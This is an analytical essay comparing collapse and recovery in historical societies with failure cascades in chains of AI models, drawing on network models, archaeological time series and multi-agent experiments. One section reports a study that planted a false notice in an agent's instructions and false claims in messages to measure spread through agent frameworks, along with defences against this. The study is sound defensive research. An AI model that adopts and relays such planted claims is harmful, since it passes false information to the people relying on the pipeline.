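Linkov and colleagues chose the political threshold by its effect on the network. Requiring one link made the network too robust, and requiring three made it collapse before they had removed anything, so they settled on two. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but there is no historical evidence that a Bronze Age kingdom needed exactly two allies. The finding that the network survives most single losses but not certain double ones therefore comes partly from the choice of threshold.

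The trade threshold has a similar problem. The team first tried a more realistic rule, in which a polity failed if it lost its only source of something irreplaceable, such as gold. Too little is known about who traded what, so they counted links instead. They report similar results for thresholds of a third, a half and two thirds, but report no results for a lower threshold. Egypt fails with 25% of its trade links left. If the threshold had been a quarter, Egypt would have met it, and the cascade could have stopped there, provided that Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia, the three states that came through the real crisis best, had political links with one another.

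The political rule also makes total collapse more likely. Every survivor needs two stable partners, so either at least three polities survive together or none do. Once Egypt has fallen, Assyria and Babylonia must fail, even with good harvests and strong armies. The model rules out a state that could live off its own land.

Linkov and colleagues reject the pairing of the Hittites with Egypt because Egypt did not totally collapse. Yet Egypt also falls in the scenario they accept, as do Assyria and Babylonia. They reply, in effect, that these three fall last, which fits the milder damage they suffered. The order gives the model some support, but the model still wrongly predicts the collapse of three of its ten polities.

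The text also contradicts itself about mainland Greece, first saying that removing it alone causes no further failure, then listing it as one of the two polities whose removal does. The contradiction matters little, since at most one more polity falls either way.

A more serious limitation is that polities in the model can't recover or find new partners, so the order and timing of losses don't affect the outcome. The Hittites and Ugarit could fall on the same day or a century apart, and the same eight polities would follow. The model therefore can't show whether it mattered that the two fell close together, which is central to the historical argument. It also can't represent gains like those of the Phoenicians.

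### The same procedure on the claims chain

The Bronze Age rules don't work for the insurer's five models, because they make the whole chain collapse before anything has gone wrong. The two-link rule first removes the extractor and the payer, which are at the ends of the chain and have only one handoff each. That leaves the summariser and the checker with one link each, so they fail too, followed by the assessor.

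The trade rule alone is no more accurate. If the summariser stops, the extractor loses its only link and counts as failed, while the assessor keeps one of its two links and counts as stable. But the extractor would keep reading invoices, and the assessor would have nothing to assess. The rule makes this error because it treats a handoff as a two-way link.

A rule that fits the chain is that a model works if its provider is running and everything it needs from earlier models arrives. Suppose that provider B has an outage and the insurer has no fallback:

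1. The summariser stops.
2. The assessor and the checker both need the summary, so they stop.
3. The payer receives no approved decisions and stops.
4. The extractor needs only the policyholder's documents, so it keeps working and the cascade ends.

Linkov and colleagues measure damage as the fraction of the remaining nodes that fail after the modeller removes the initial ones. Here three of the other four models have stopped, so the damage is 75%.

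Suppose the insurer arranges for provider E to run the summariser whenever B can't. An outage at either provider alone then stops no models, but if both go down, the same three models stop as before. The summariser has the same weakness as the Bronze Age network, which survived the loss of Ugarit but not the loss of both Ugarit and the Hittites. The fallback helps only if E is working when B fails, so it would be little help if both rented the same data centre.

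The other providers have no fallback, and an outage at each has a different effect:

| Provider down | Models that stop at once | Models that stop later | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extractor | Summariser, assessor, checker, payer | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| C | Assessor, checker | Payer | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| D | Payer | None | 0 of 4 (0%) |

These percentages are a poor guide to what customers would experience. Provider D's outage scores zero because nothing comes after the payer, yet no policyholder receives any money. Outages at A and C also stop all payments. For a chain, counting finished claims makes more sense than counting working models, and by that measure a single fallback protects against only one of the four possible outages.

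The chain's uptime falls steeply but smoothly as its providers become less reliable, whereas the two interdependent networks break down suddenly. If each of the four providers is up a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, the chain without a fallback runs for p⁴ of the time, which is 96% when p is 99% and 66% when p is 90%. With an equally reliable fallback for every provider, the chain would run 96% of the time even when p is 90%.

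### Fallbacks under load

The procedure assumes that a fallback takes over perfectly. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this assumption with software that switches conversations from one AI provider to another. Both work for Metriqual, which makes such software. They wrote 150 conversations in which the user mentions a fact at the start, such as a favourite cuisine, and asks about it at the end. The first provider failed at the moment the user asked about the fact, and the software sent the question to the second.

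Over five runs, the second model recalled the fact in none of 750 cases when it received only the last message, and in 744 when it received the whole conversation. With only the last message, every request still got an answer, so the operator's monitoring would have shown a successful switch, even though the software had replaced a service failure with answers that lacked the fact. The insurer could avoid this by sending provider E everything that B would have received.

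Pandey and Singh also found that switching to a fallback provider can make the fallback fail. In an early test, 100 conversations moved at once to a provider that accepted only 15 requests a minute. The software retried each rejected request after exactly two seconds, so the requests kept arriving together and the provider kept rejecting them. Eventually the switching software crashed. Longer, randomized waits solved the problem.

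B's outage caused E's in terms of the removal procedure, although nobody would have drawn a link between the two providers. A modeller could include this effect by giving each node a capacity and adding the traffic that moves to it when another node fails. Bronze Age states may have had a similar problem if several turned to the same supplier after losing another, but Linkov and colleagues' model leaves this out too.

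### Recovery and the direction of links

The assumption that nothing recovers by itself suits some AI failures better than societies. If the extractor's misread amount reaches the insurer's database, it stays wrong until a person or program corrects it, even if the extractor is restarted. People in a damaged society, by contrast, replant fields and look for new trading partners without anyone outside telling them to. The assumption also fits outages poorly because providers normally restore their service, so a model of outages would need to put nodes back as well as remove them.

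A false figure doesn't stop any model from running, so it also needs a different rule for failure. One cautious option is to treat everything after the error as suspect. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose this for banks, which would block any AI agent that relies, directly or indirectly, on one that has failed its tests. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one that executes trades failed, the rule blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. They also prove that the rule always blocks exactly the downstream agents.

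The proof describes what the bank would switch off, which may be more than the error would reach, since a checker might catch a false figure, for instance. Estimating how often this happens requires a contagion model in which errors spread with some probability. Blocking still gives an upper limit on how far the error could spread. In the claims chain, a false summary makes the assessor, the checker and the payer suspect, and these are the same three models that stop when provider B is down. Provider E doesn't help when the summary is false, because B is still answering and nothing triggers the switch to E.

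Two-way links are a reasonable simplification for Bronze Age trade, in which goods almost always moved in both directions. They are wrong for most handoffs between AI models, which run one way. Damage in a one-way chain can only move forward, so it cannot cascade back and forth as it does between the power grid and its servers. Some AI systems contain loops, such as when a checker returns a decision for revision. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle these by treating each pass through the loop as a new set of agents and limiting the number of passes.

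Mutual dependence is more likely between the companies that supply AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Some of these relationships run in both directions. Microsoft, for example, sells cloud computing to OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in its own products. This would be a loop like the one between the grid and its servers only if Microsoft's cloud needed those models to run.

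The tenth of companies with the most ties account for about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a network with a few such hubs withstands random losses well on its own, but does worse than a more even network when it and another network depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and can fail when that node is cut off. Cen and colleagues conclude that the AI supply network is sensitive to the failure of its best-connected firms, but they did not remove any firms from the network to test this. Others could run that test with their public data, but would first have to separate the suppliers a company cannot work without from those it could quickly replace, and press releases seldom include that information.

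## What archaeological time series show about decline and recovery

Polities in the Bronze Age network model could fail but never recover. Most real populations recover to some extent, and archaeologists can follow the process where they have enough dated remains. Radiocarbon dates exist for every inhabited continent and reach back tens of thousands of years, but each date may be wrong by decades. Tree rings can give the exact year someone felled a tree, but few regions have long tree-ring records.

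### Measuring 154 downturns

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared declines in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from a period as a rough measure of human activity, because more people leave more hearths, bones and rubbish. For each region they combined the dates into a curve, fitted a model of steady exponential growth, and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from that model. They defined a downturn as a period when the real curve fell below the range containing 90% of the simulations. They excluded downturns of ten years or less as possible artefacts, which left 154.

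They scored each downturn using the level of activity at its start (b), at its lowest point (x) and at its end (e):

- Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)
- Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose activity starts at 100, falls to 60 and has recovered to 90 when the downturn ends. The drop is 40 and the remaining shortfall is 10. Resistance is 1 − 80/140 = 0.43, on a scale where 1 means no decline and 0 means total loss. Resilience is 80/50 − 1 = 0.6, where 1 means full recovery and 0 means no recovery.

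The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 downturns lasted more than 500. Activity fell by more than half in 53 cases. Median resilience was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78% of what was lost. But 86% of downturns ended with activity below its starting level, and the next downturn often interrupted the return to normal. Aridity was the most common environmental cause, but 65 downturns had no clear cause, and Riris and colleagues found no significant difference in resistance or resilience between the categories of cause.

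They describe resilience as a rate of recovery, but their formula doesn't include time. A population that regains three quarters of its loss in 50 years gets the same score as one that takes 500. The formula also treats an overshoot like a shortfall, so a population that ends at 110 scores 0.6, the same as the one that ends at 90. The score therefore measures how close a population came to its old level, and the speed of recovery has to be judged from the length of the downturn.

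### Whether frequent trouble builds resilience

Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns were better at both resisting and recovering from them. Frequency was the only predictor that the statistical selection procedure kept, and its effect was larger for resistance (η² = 0.46, a share of the variance) than for resilience (0.29). They suggest that survivors of repeated crises learned about their landscape and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than people who lived mainly from the sea or from a mixture of sources, so on this account farming made people more vulnerable but also gave them more practice at recovering.

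The way they calculated frequency makes this conclusion less secure. They numbered the downturns within each region, divided each downturn's number by "its duration" and multiplied by 1,000. If "its duration" means the length of the downturn itself, a region's fifth downturn has a frequency of 100 per millennium if it lasts 50 years and 10 if it lasts 500, regardless of how often downturns occurred. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so they would look both frequent and mild.

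The results suggest that each downturn's frequency was calculated by dividing its number in the sequence by its own duration. The Cape region of South Africa had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, or 1.7 per millennium, yet its median frequency is listed as 2.41. If that figure is a logarithm, as the method describes, it means 257 per millennium in base 10, and 11 even with natural logarithms. A ninth downturn lasting 35 years would give 257. At least part of the link between frequency and resistance may therefore come from the arithmetic. Counting the downturns in, say, the preceding thousand years would better test whether populations learned from earlier downturns.

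Survival may also bias the result. A region can have a ninth downturn only if people stayed after the eighth or later returned. The sample also leaves out regions where archaeologists had reported no downturns, so it can't show whether people with no history of downturns would have coped worse.

### What the dates leave out

There is good evidence that radiocarbon curves reflect population to some degree. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compared them with the age structure of cemeteries, an independent sign of population growth, and found that the two agreed. But the curves also reflect what archaeologists chose to date. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* found an apparent fall in population just after 6000 BC that may only reflect researchers' preference for dating the region's earliest farming sites.

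A population may recover in numbers without the same society recovering. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026) examines a collective grave at Bury, north of Paris, that people used around 3200–3100 BC and again, after a gap, until about 2470 BC. The team analysed 132 genomes and found no relatives across the gap. On average, people in the later group had more than 80% of their ancestry from a population that had lived in Iberia, and simulations ruled out complete continuity between the groups. A count of radiocarbon dates would show activity falling and then rising again, even though the later population was largely a different one.

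The dates also cannot show whether a government, a script or a trade route survived. A downturn here means a fall in activity, which may or may not accompany a collapse as Tainter defines it.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Annual records allow a different test, for changes in the speed of recovery before a collapse. It is based on the theory of critical slowing down, which holds that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Renfrew's catastrophe model can show why. If centralisation, x, changes at the rate 3x − x³ + b, it comes to rest where x³ − 3x − b = 0, the equation from his model. Near such a resting point, a small disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ = 3 − 3x².

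When conditions are neutral (b = 0), the centralised state rests at x = √3 and λ is −6. At b = −1.9, it rests at about x = 1.18 and still looks fairly centralised, but λ is only about −1.2 and recovery takes five times as long. At b = −2, λ reaches zero and the state no longer recovers.

Nobody can disturb an ancient society and time its recovery. But random shocks such as bad harvests disturb it constantly, and slow recovery leaves traces in the record. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the standard formulas:

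- The autocorrelation between two readings taken a time τ apart is e^(λτ).
- The variance is −σ²/(2λ), where σ is the strength of the shocks.

When readings are 0.1 time units apart, lowering b from 0 to −1.9 raises the autocorrelation from 0.55 to 0.89 and makes the variance about five times as large. High autocorrelation in a yearly record means that this year's departure from normal resembles last year's, because the effects of each shock take longer to fade.

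### Tree-cutting in the Pueblo Southwest

*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) looks for signs of lost resilience in the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300. Archaeologists had collected timbers from Pueblo settlements for a century, and a timber's outermost ring can give the year the tree was cut. Yearly counts of felled trees show several long building booms, each ending in a slump. The slumps roughly coincide with changes in architecture, pottery and settlement.

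The team's explanation is based on loyalty to an established way of life. In their model, each person's attitude depends on how severe hunger, violence and other problems seem, and on what other people think. If people conform strongly, the average attitude hardly changes as problems grow, then suddenly reverses. Unrest after a bad harvest also takes longer to fade as the reversal approaches. Tree-cutting is an indirect measure of attitudes and unrest, but the argument requires only that fear or discontent affected how much people built.

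For each boom, Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend from the counts and calculated the autocorrelation from one year to the next within a moving window, usually 60 years long. They left out the slump because including it could have made autocorrelation rise. They also produced 1,000 randomised versions of each series to see how often such a rise would appear by chance. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transitions, and the probability of the combined result arising by chance was 0.0038. Variance rose as well.

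Climate alone does not explain the slumps. Poor maize years also occurred throughout the booms without ending them, and some of these were worse than the poor years just before a slump. The team also considered whether people had kept building whatever they built the year before out of habit. That would raise autocorrelation but probably not variance.

The exception is the last transition, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area in the late thirteenth century. Both measures moved erratically in the decades before it. Scheffer and colleagues think this departure may have had outside causes, including a severe downturn in the climate and pressure from other groups. The series may also have been too short to show a trend, because they divided the final boom in two at 1217, when building suddenly dropped. Archaeologists recognise no new cultural period at that date, so the score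 of four out of five depends partly on this division.

### How far to trust the warning

The team selected only Pueblo series that end in a slump, so these series can't show how often slowing occurs when no change follows. For honeybees, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison, between five hives that collapsed under a mite infestation and five that survived after treatment. It scores each signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In daily temperatures, autocorrelation scored 0.48 and variance 0.32. In readings taken every 20 minutes, they scored 0.38 and 0.53. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, scoring 0.57 in the daily data and 0.66 in the 20-minute data.

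Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but simulations gave a similar result. The simulated colonies slowed down before collapsing, but a year of data was too short to detect this reliably. In a series of 10,000 days, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days. The Pueblo record has annual data spanning centuries, which most archaeological records lack.

The signals can also mislead for other reasons. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), variance and autocorrelation can both rise with no tipping point nearby because the pattern of random shocks has changed. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) proposes reducing false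 alarms by looking for the accelerating rise in variance that theory predicts and ignoring a steady one, but this would not help with a signal that comes too late.

A signal that correctly warns of a major change may still be of little use for predicting the outcome. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo regions, Zuni and Mesa Verde, during the droughts of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In both regions, settlements became much more unequal in size before a major change. At Zuni, the whole population moved from scattered small buildings into large planned towns between about 1260 and 1300. Mesa Verde lost its entire population, perhaps 20,000 people in the core area alone, and they never returned to live there.

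Spielmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to institutions. Zuni communities replaced restricted ceremonial buildings with open plazas that could hold large crowds, while restricted buildings still made up 44% of Mesa Verde's communal structures in the final decades. Zuni also had enough new farmland for the people who moved. Two regions are too few to show whether institutions or farmland mattered more.

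The emptying of Mesa Verde was part of the same departure that left no clear signal in the tree-cutting record. One study measured variation between settlements in 50-year steps, and the other measured variation from year to year. Whether archaeologists see warning signs in a society's record can therefore depend on what they measure.

### Do states weaken with age?

If societies lose resilience as they grow older, old states should fail more often than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of a state ending rose steeply during roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the analysis covered 324 states over five millennia. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* describes an earlier study of 42 empires, which found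 that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer study should carry more weight because its sample is much larger.

The levelling off is harder to interpret. It could mean that states stop weakening, or that the fragile ones have already ended, leaving sturdier states whose average risk stays level even though each keeps weakening with age. *Key concepts*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains that the underlying dataset includes conquests, transformations and changes of dynasty as well as collapses. An old state conquered by a stronger neighbour may not have weakened before it ended.

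### Recovery after the Bronze Age

The eastern Mediterranean took about four centuries to rebuild a trading network comparable to the one it lost after 1200 BC. In the new network, small states such as the Phoenician cities replaced some of the fallen kingdoms. Kemp and Cline attribute the Hittites' survival in Syria to a semi-feudal structure made of separable parts.

Iron gradually replaced bronze for tools and weapons. Iron ore is common, so smiths who learned to work it no longer depended on tin from Afghanistan. Alphabetic writing also spread. The Mycenaean palaces had used a script of about 90 syllable signs, known mainly to their clerks, and the script disappeared with the palaces. By the eighth century BC, Greeks were writing with an alphabet of about two dozen letters, adapted from the Phoenician one.

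Before 1200 BC, smiths already knew how to work iron and scribes at Ugarit wrote with an alphabet. The collapse may have helped both innovations spread by disrupting the tin trade and removing the palace clerks, but iron and the alphabet might have replaced bronze and older scripts anyway, only more slowly.

Holling's adaptive cycle is an attempt to explain such renewal. It has four phases:

1. Growth, when newcomers exploit open opportunities.
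2. Conservation, when established structures tie up most resources and become rigid.
3. Release, when a disturbance breaks those structures down.
4. Reorganisation, when the freed resources allow new arrangements.

Cline alludes to the last two phases of Holling's cycle, omega and alpha, when describing the end of the Bronze Age. The Pueblo record also fits the cycle in some respects. Archaeologists have proposed that people conformed during building booms and experimented during slumps. The signs of slowing appeared while the established way of life still seemed to be thriving.

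But the cycle has no set durations and no threshold for moving from one phase to the next, so a historian can fit almost any rise and fall to its four phases afterwards. It is also vague about what gets renewed. The people of Mesa Verde rebuilt their lives elsewhere, while at Bury the newcomers were largely a different population. A region, a people and a state can each have a different history after the same collapse. Cline also objects on moral grounds to describing such events only as transformation, because this can hide how much people suffered.

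### Three effects of slow recovery

The more slowly a society recovers from a shock, the more activity it loses in total. If a shock removes a fraction d of normal activity and the remaining gap closes at a rate r per year, the total loss is d/r years' worth of activity. For a 40% drop, the loss is eight years' worth when r is 0.05 and forty when r is 0.01. Slow recovery also leaves a society more exposed to the next shock, because more of the earlier loss remains. If a shock removes 20% of the normal level every 30 years and the losses add up, the gap just after each shock eventually settles at d/(1 − e^(−30r)), which is 26% at the faster rate and 77% at the slower one.

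The same delay leaves time for people to reorganise. When Cretans rebuilt their palaces after the earthquakes, they kept the palace system. After 1200 BC, Greece went without palaces or writing for so long that nobody was left who could restore the old script, and Greeks adopted a simpler one. However, the statistical evidence that people used the delay to reorganise is thin. Riris and colleagues recorded whether each downturn brought cultural change, but only the frequency of downturns remained in their final models of recovery.

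Slowing recovery from small disturbances can also warn of a coming collapse, whereas prolonged harm and the chance to reorganise follow a large disturbance. The warning depends on a change in speed, so a society that has always recovered slowly gives none. If a society's recovery from a bad harvest lengthens from one year to two, however, that may be a clear signal, even though two years is still quick. Whether AI chains show any of these effects is a separate question, but faster repair need not remove the warning from any system, as long as someone keeps timing the recoveries.

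## Experiments on errors passed from model to model

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how far errors spread through groups of AI models. In some experiments one false statement reached every model, while in others the answers improved from one model to the next. Much of this difference depends on whether the later models had any way to detect errors.

### Errors that nobody corrects

People commonly expect errors to accumulate. Reid and colleagues, for example, write that in long plans, which have no correct answer to check against, early errors compound over every later step. In the simplest version of this idea, each step goes wrong with probability v and one error anywhere spoils the result, so a chain of d steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − v)^d. With v = 5%, this probability is 23% for the five-model claims chain and 40% for a chain of ten.

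In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) states that the formula is exact when all steps have the same error rate, their errors are independent, and an error at any step makes the result wrong. If a later step can undo an earlier error, the formula gives only an upper limit. It is also too high if errors tend to coincide because the models share blind spots. For example, if ten models all misread the same 5% of claims, the chain gets only 5% of claims wrong.

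Even modest repair lowers the figure a lot. Suppose each model also has a chance r of repairing an inherited error. If a share e of results is wrong after a given step, the share after the next is e(1 − r) + (1 − e)v, which levels off at v/(v + r) over many steps. With v = 5% and r = 20%, 19% of results are wrong after ten steps, and the share never passes 20%, however long the chain. The experiments differ mainly in their estimates of r.

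### A contagion model of false claims

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe spread and repair together, using equations of the kind that epidemiologists use for disease. They follow one false claim through a group of agents that work in repeated rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, then:

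sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

- δ is the recovery rate, the chance per round that an agent drops the claim. The first term is therefore the chance that the agent already had the claim and kept it.
- β is the adoption rate, the chance per round that an agent takes the claim from another agent that has it.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i receives agent j's output and 0 if it does not. Together these entries form the link matrix, A.
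- The product (∏) is the chance that agent i takes the claim from none of its sources. The square brackets therefore contain the chance that it takes the claim from at least one.

In an example with three agents that all receive each other's output, β = 0.37, δ = 0.025, and only the first agent starts with the claim. After one round, the first agent still has it with probability 1 − 0.025 = 0.975. Each of the others has one source with the claim and one without, so it adopts the claim with probability 1 − (1 − 0.37)(1 − 0) = 0.37. The average probability over the group, which Xie and colleagues call coverage, rises from 33% to 57% after the first round and to 75% after the second.

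They also derive that a small error grows when βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the link matrix and measures how strongly the links feed back into each other. It is 2 for three fully linked agents, so βρ(A) is 0.74, far above the recovery rate δ of 0.025. At first, the expected number of agents with the claim grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) = 1.715 per round, which matches the worked example (0.975 + 0.37 + 0.37).

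### Why the growth condition fails for a one-way chain

The condition doesn't work for a chain in which outputs only move forward, like the insurer's. Such a chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition becomes 0 > δ, which is never true. Yet when Xie and colleagues passed a marker through groups of five agents, it spread almost as widely in a one-way chain as in the other arrangements. The spectral radii below follow from the links between agents that Xie and colleagues describe.

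| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub, four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Fully linked | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The condition applies to the very long run. Once the first agent in a chain drops the claim, no other agent can give it back. The second agent then loses its source, and so on down the chain until the claim dies out. But with δ = 0.005, an agent keeps a claim for 200 rounds on average, and these runs lasted only five. The full equation also applies to short runs. If only the first of five agents starts with the claim, the equation gives 93% coverage after four rounds.

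A deployment chain often runs only once for each job, so the chance that an error gets through is the product of the adoption rates at the handoffs. If each of the four models after the extractor adopts a misread amount with probability β, the amount reaches the payer with probability β⁴, which is 72% when β is 0.92 and 2% when β is 0.37. The insurer would therefore learn more from measuring β at each handoff than from calculating a spectral radius.

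### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues next tested six software frameworks for running groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. Two arranged the agents in a chain, two put a coordinator at the centre, and two let all the agents share one conversation. The researchers placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent adopted it. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Some groups included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

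These results are less surprising because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which developers train models to follow. Its acceptance of the notice therefore did not test how well it recognises falsehoods. In separate runs, the team inserted false claims through ordinary messages and checked whether they survived in the finished work. Plainly stated claims rarely did, although in one framework, MetaGPT, they survived in 47% of runs on mathematics problems. Claims that looked like a legitimate part of the task usually survived. The insurer's misread amount would probably be a claim of this second kind.

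In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a claim that began with the coordinator always spread to the whole group. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the coordinator's central position, but this can't be the whole explanation. If β were the same for every link and recovery were close to zero, a worker's claim would soon reach the coordinator and then everyone else. The low rates suggest that coordinators adopt less from workers than workers adopt from coordinators. If the rates count agents, one affected agent in a group of four would already make 25%, so some workers may also have ignored the claim or never had a turn.

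### How often agents drop a false claim

The recovery rates in the table of five-agent groups are close to zero, but they are weak evidence of how well agents correct errors. The marker in that experiment was a meaningless random codeword, so it contained no error to correct. An agent counted as recovered only if it left the codeword out of its next message.

Fits to the logs of false claims are more informative. Across the six frameworks, δ ranged from 0 to 0.02. A further fit to two of them, with no defence in place, gave 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen, compared with 0.000 and 0.002 in the first fit, so the estimates can't be precise. When a claim reaches nearly every agent within a few rounds, there is little time to observe agents dropping it, and a higher β can offset a higher δ in the fit. The logs do support the more limited conclusion that agents seldom dropped a false claim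 during a run.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time because later work builds on them. Their measurements support only part of this. They counted the rounds of work that contained the error before someone intervened, and found an average of 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The count shows how much work someone would have to redo, but it is bound to rise when correction comes later, and it does not show whether any late correction failed. In the claims chain, a correction straight after the extractor changes one field, while a correction after the payer means getting money back from a customer.

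### Blocking claims at the handoffs

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built a program that checks every message between agents:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record goes through. A claim that contradicts the record goes back to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
3. It treats any other claim as uncertain. The lightest setting passes these on with a label, the middle setting checks the ones from influential agents against outside evidence, and the strictest setting checks them all.
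4. It records where each claim came from, so that someone can later trace an error to its origin.

The team compared this with asking agents to review their own messages before sending them. Costs are given in tokens, the fragments of text that providers usually charge for.

| Method | Runs whose final result was free of the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
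| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, lightest | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, middle | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strictest | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The strictest setting cost 2.7 times as many tokens as the lightest and gained five percentage points.

The theory of contagion predicts that cutting a link will protect the parts beyond it. Later agents mostly stayed free of the error when the program blocked individual claims. When it detected false claims without blocking them, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the error, against 2.2% with no defence. These results support the theory for AI agents, at least for errors that an experimenter has planted.

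The comparison also reproduced the opposite danger, fragmentation, in which cutting a link harms the parts that rely on it. Another method, which replaced each suspicious message with a placeholder, kept the error out of the final result in 79% of runs. But only 11% of runs produced a usable result without the error, because the later agents lost the rest of the message along with the false claim. Claim tracking avoids most of this damage by removing only the false part.

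The defence seems to have worked by preventing agents from adopting the claim. In LangGraph, the lightest setting reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, while δ fell from 0.08 to zero. Even under the strictest setting, βρ(A) stayed above δ, so the condition for growth still held, yet only 4% of agents had the claim at the end. With β so low, the claim spread too slowly to reach many agents in a short run.

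Claim tracking needs a trusted source to check against. Xie and colleagues supplied a knowledge base they had built. In the insurance claims chain, the program would need the policyholder's invoice, because it cannot detect from a record of confirmed claims that the first reading of the amount was wrong.

### Answers that improve along the chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that models make on their own and reached a more hopeful result. They asked chains of two or three models about ten subjects, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire, with 250 runs for each chain length. Each model received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

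The team split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score combines another model's judgement of the claims with a measure of how poorly they match a list of reference facts. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

The team also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. It classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened errors, 21% as unchanged errors and 7% as worsened errors. In another 15%, a later model deleted the claim or made a correct one wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from omitting claims. Omitting even a true claim can improve the score, because the claim counts as unsupported if nothing on the reference list resembles it. A separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

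The order of the models accounts for another part of the improvement. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 came first in every main run and LLaMA-3-70B came last in every chain of three. LLaMA's average over the whole experiment matches the average of all third answers to six decimal places. A fall from the first answer to the third may therefore show only that LLaMA scores better than GPT-5.3 on this measure.

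Testing the models in six different orders helps to separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.417 when GPT-5.3 came first, so it scored about 0.085 better when it had earlier answers to work from. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished about 0.065 lower than those ending with GPT-5.3. By this rough estimate, slightly more than half of the original fall of 0.150 came from revising earlier answers, and the rest from the choice of last model. Accuracy hardly fell when GPT-5.3 came last, so the small drop in accuracy may also have more to do with LLaMA than with the length of the chain.

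### Errors that become harder to detect

Jamshidi and colleagues had each model rewrite the same answer, but models in a business pipeline usually turn their input into something different. Singh and Pawar studied a pipeline of this kind in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using four agents that analyse company finances. They planted 346 errors at the first stage. A wrong figure went into a calculation, the calculation into a written account, and the account into a conclusion that the last agent approved.

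GPT-4o, as a checker, detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. The share of errors that escaped detection was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. If escapes were independent, about 11% of errors would get past all three handoffs, but Singh and Pawar report that 23.7% reached the final output completely undetected. The gap may exist because some errors are hard to detect at every stage, or because the two figures measure slightly different things.

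The timing of checks had a large effect on how many errors survived. With the same verification tools, 16.2% of errors survived checks at every handoff, while 58.4% survived a single check at the end. The single check lowered the share of surviving errors by only 2.3 percentage points compared with no check.

A wrong amount in the claims chain would probably follow a similar course. Anyone comparing it with the invoice would see that $18,400 is a misreading of $1,840. The summary mentions the amount only in a sentence about water damage to a kitchen, and the payer receives it as an approved sum. Rappaport described the same loss of information in human hierarchies.

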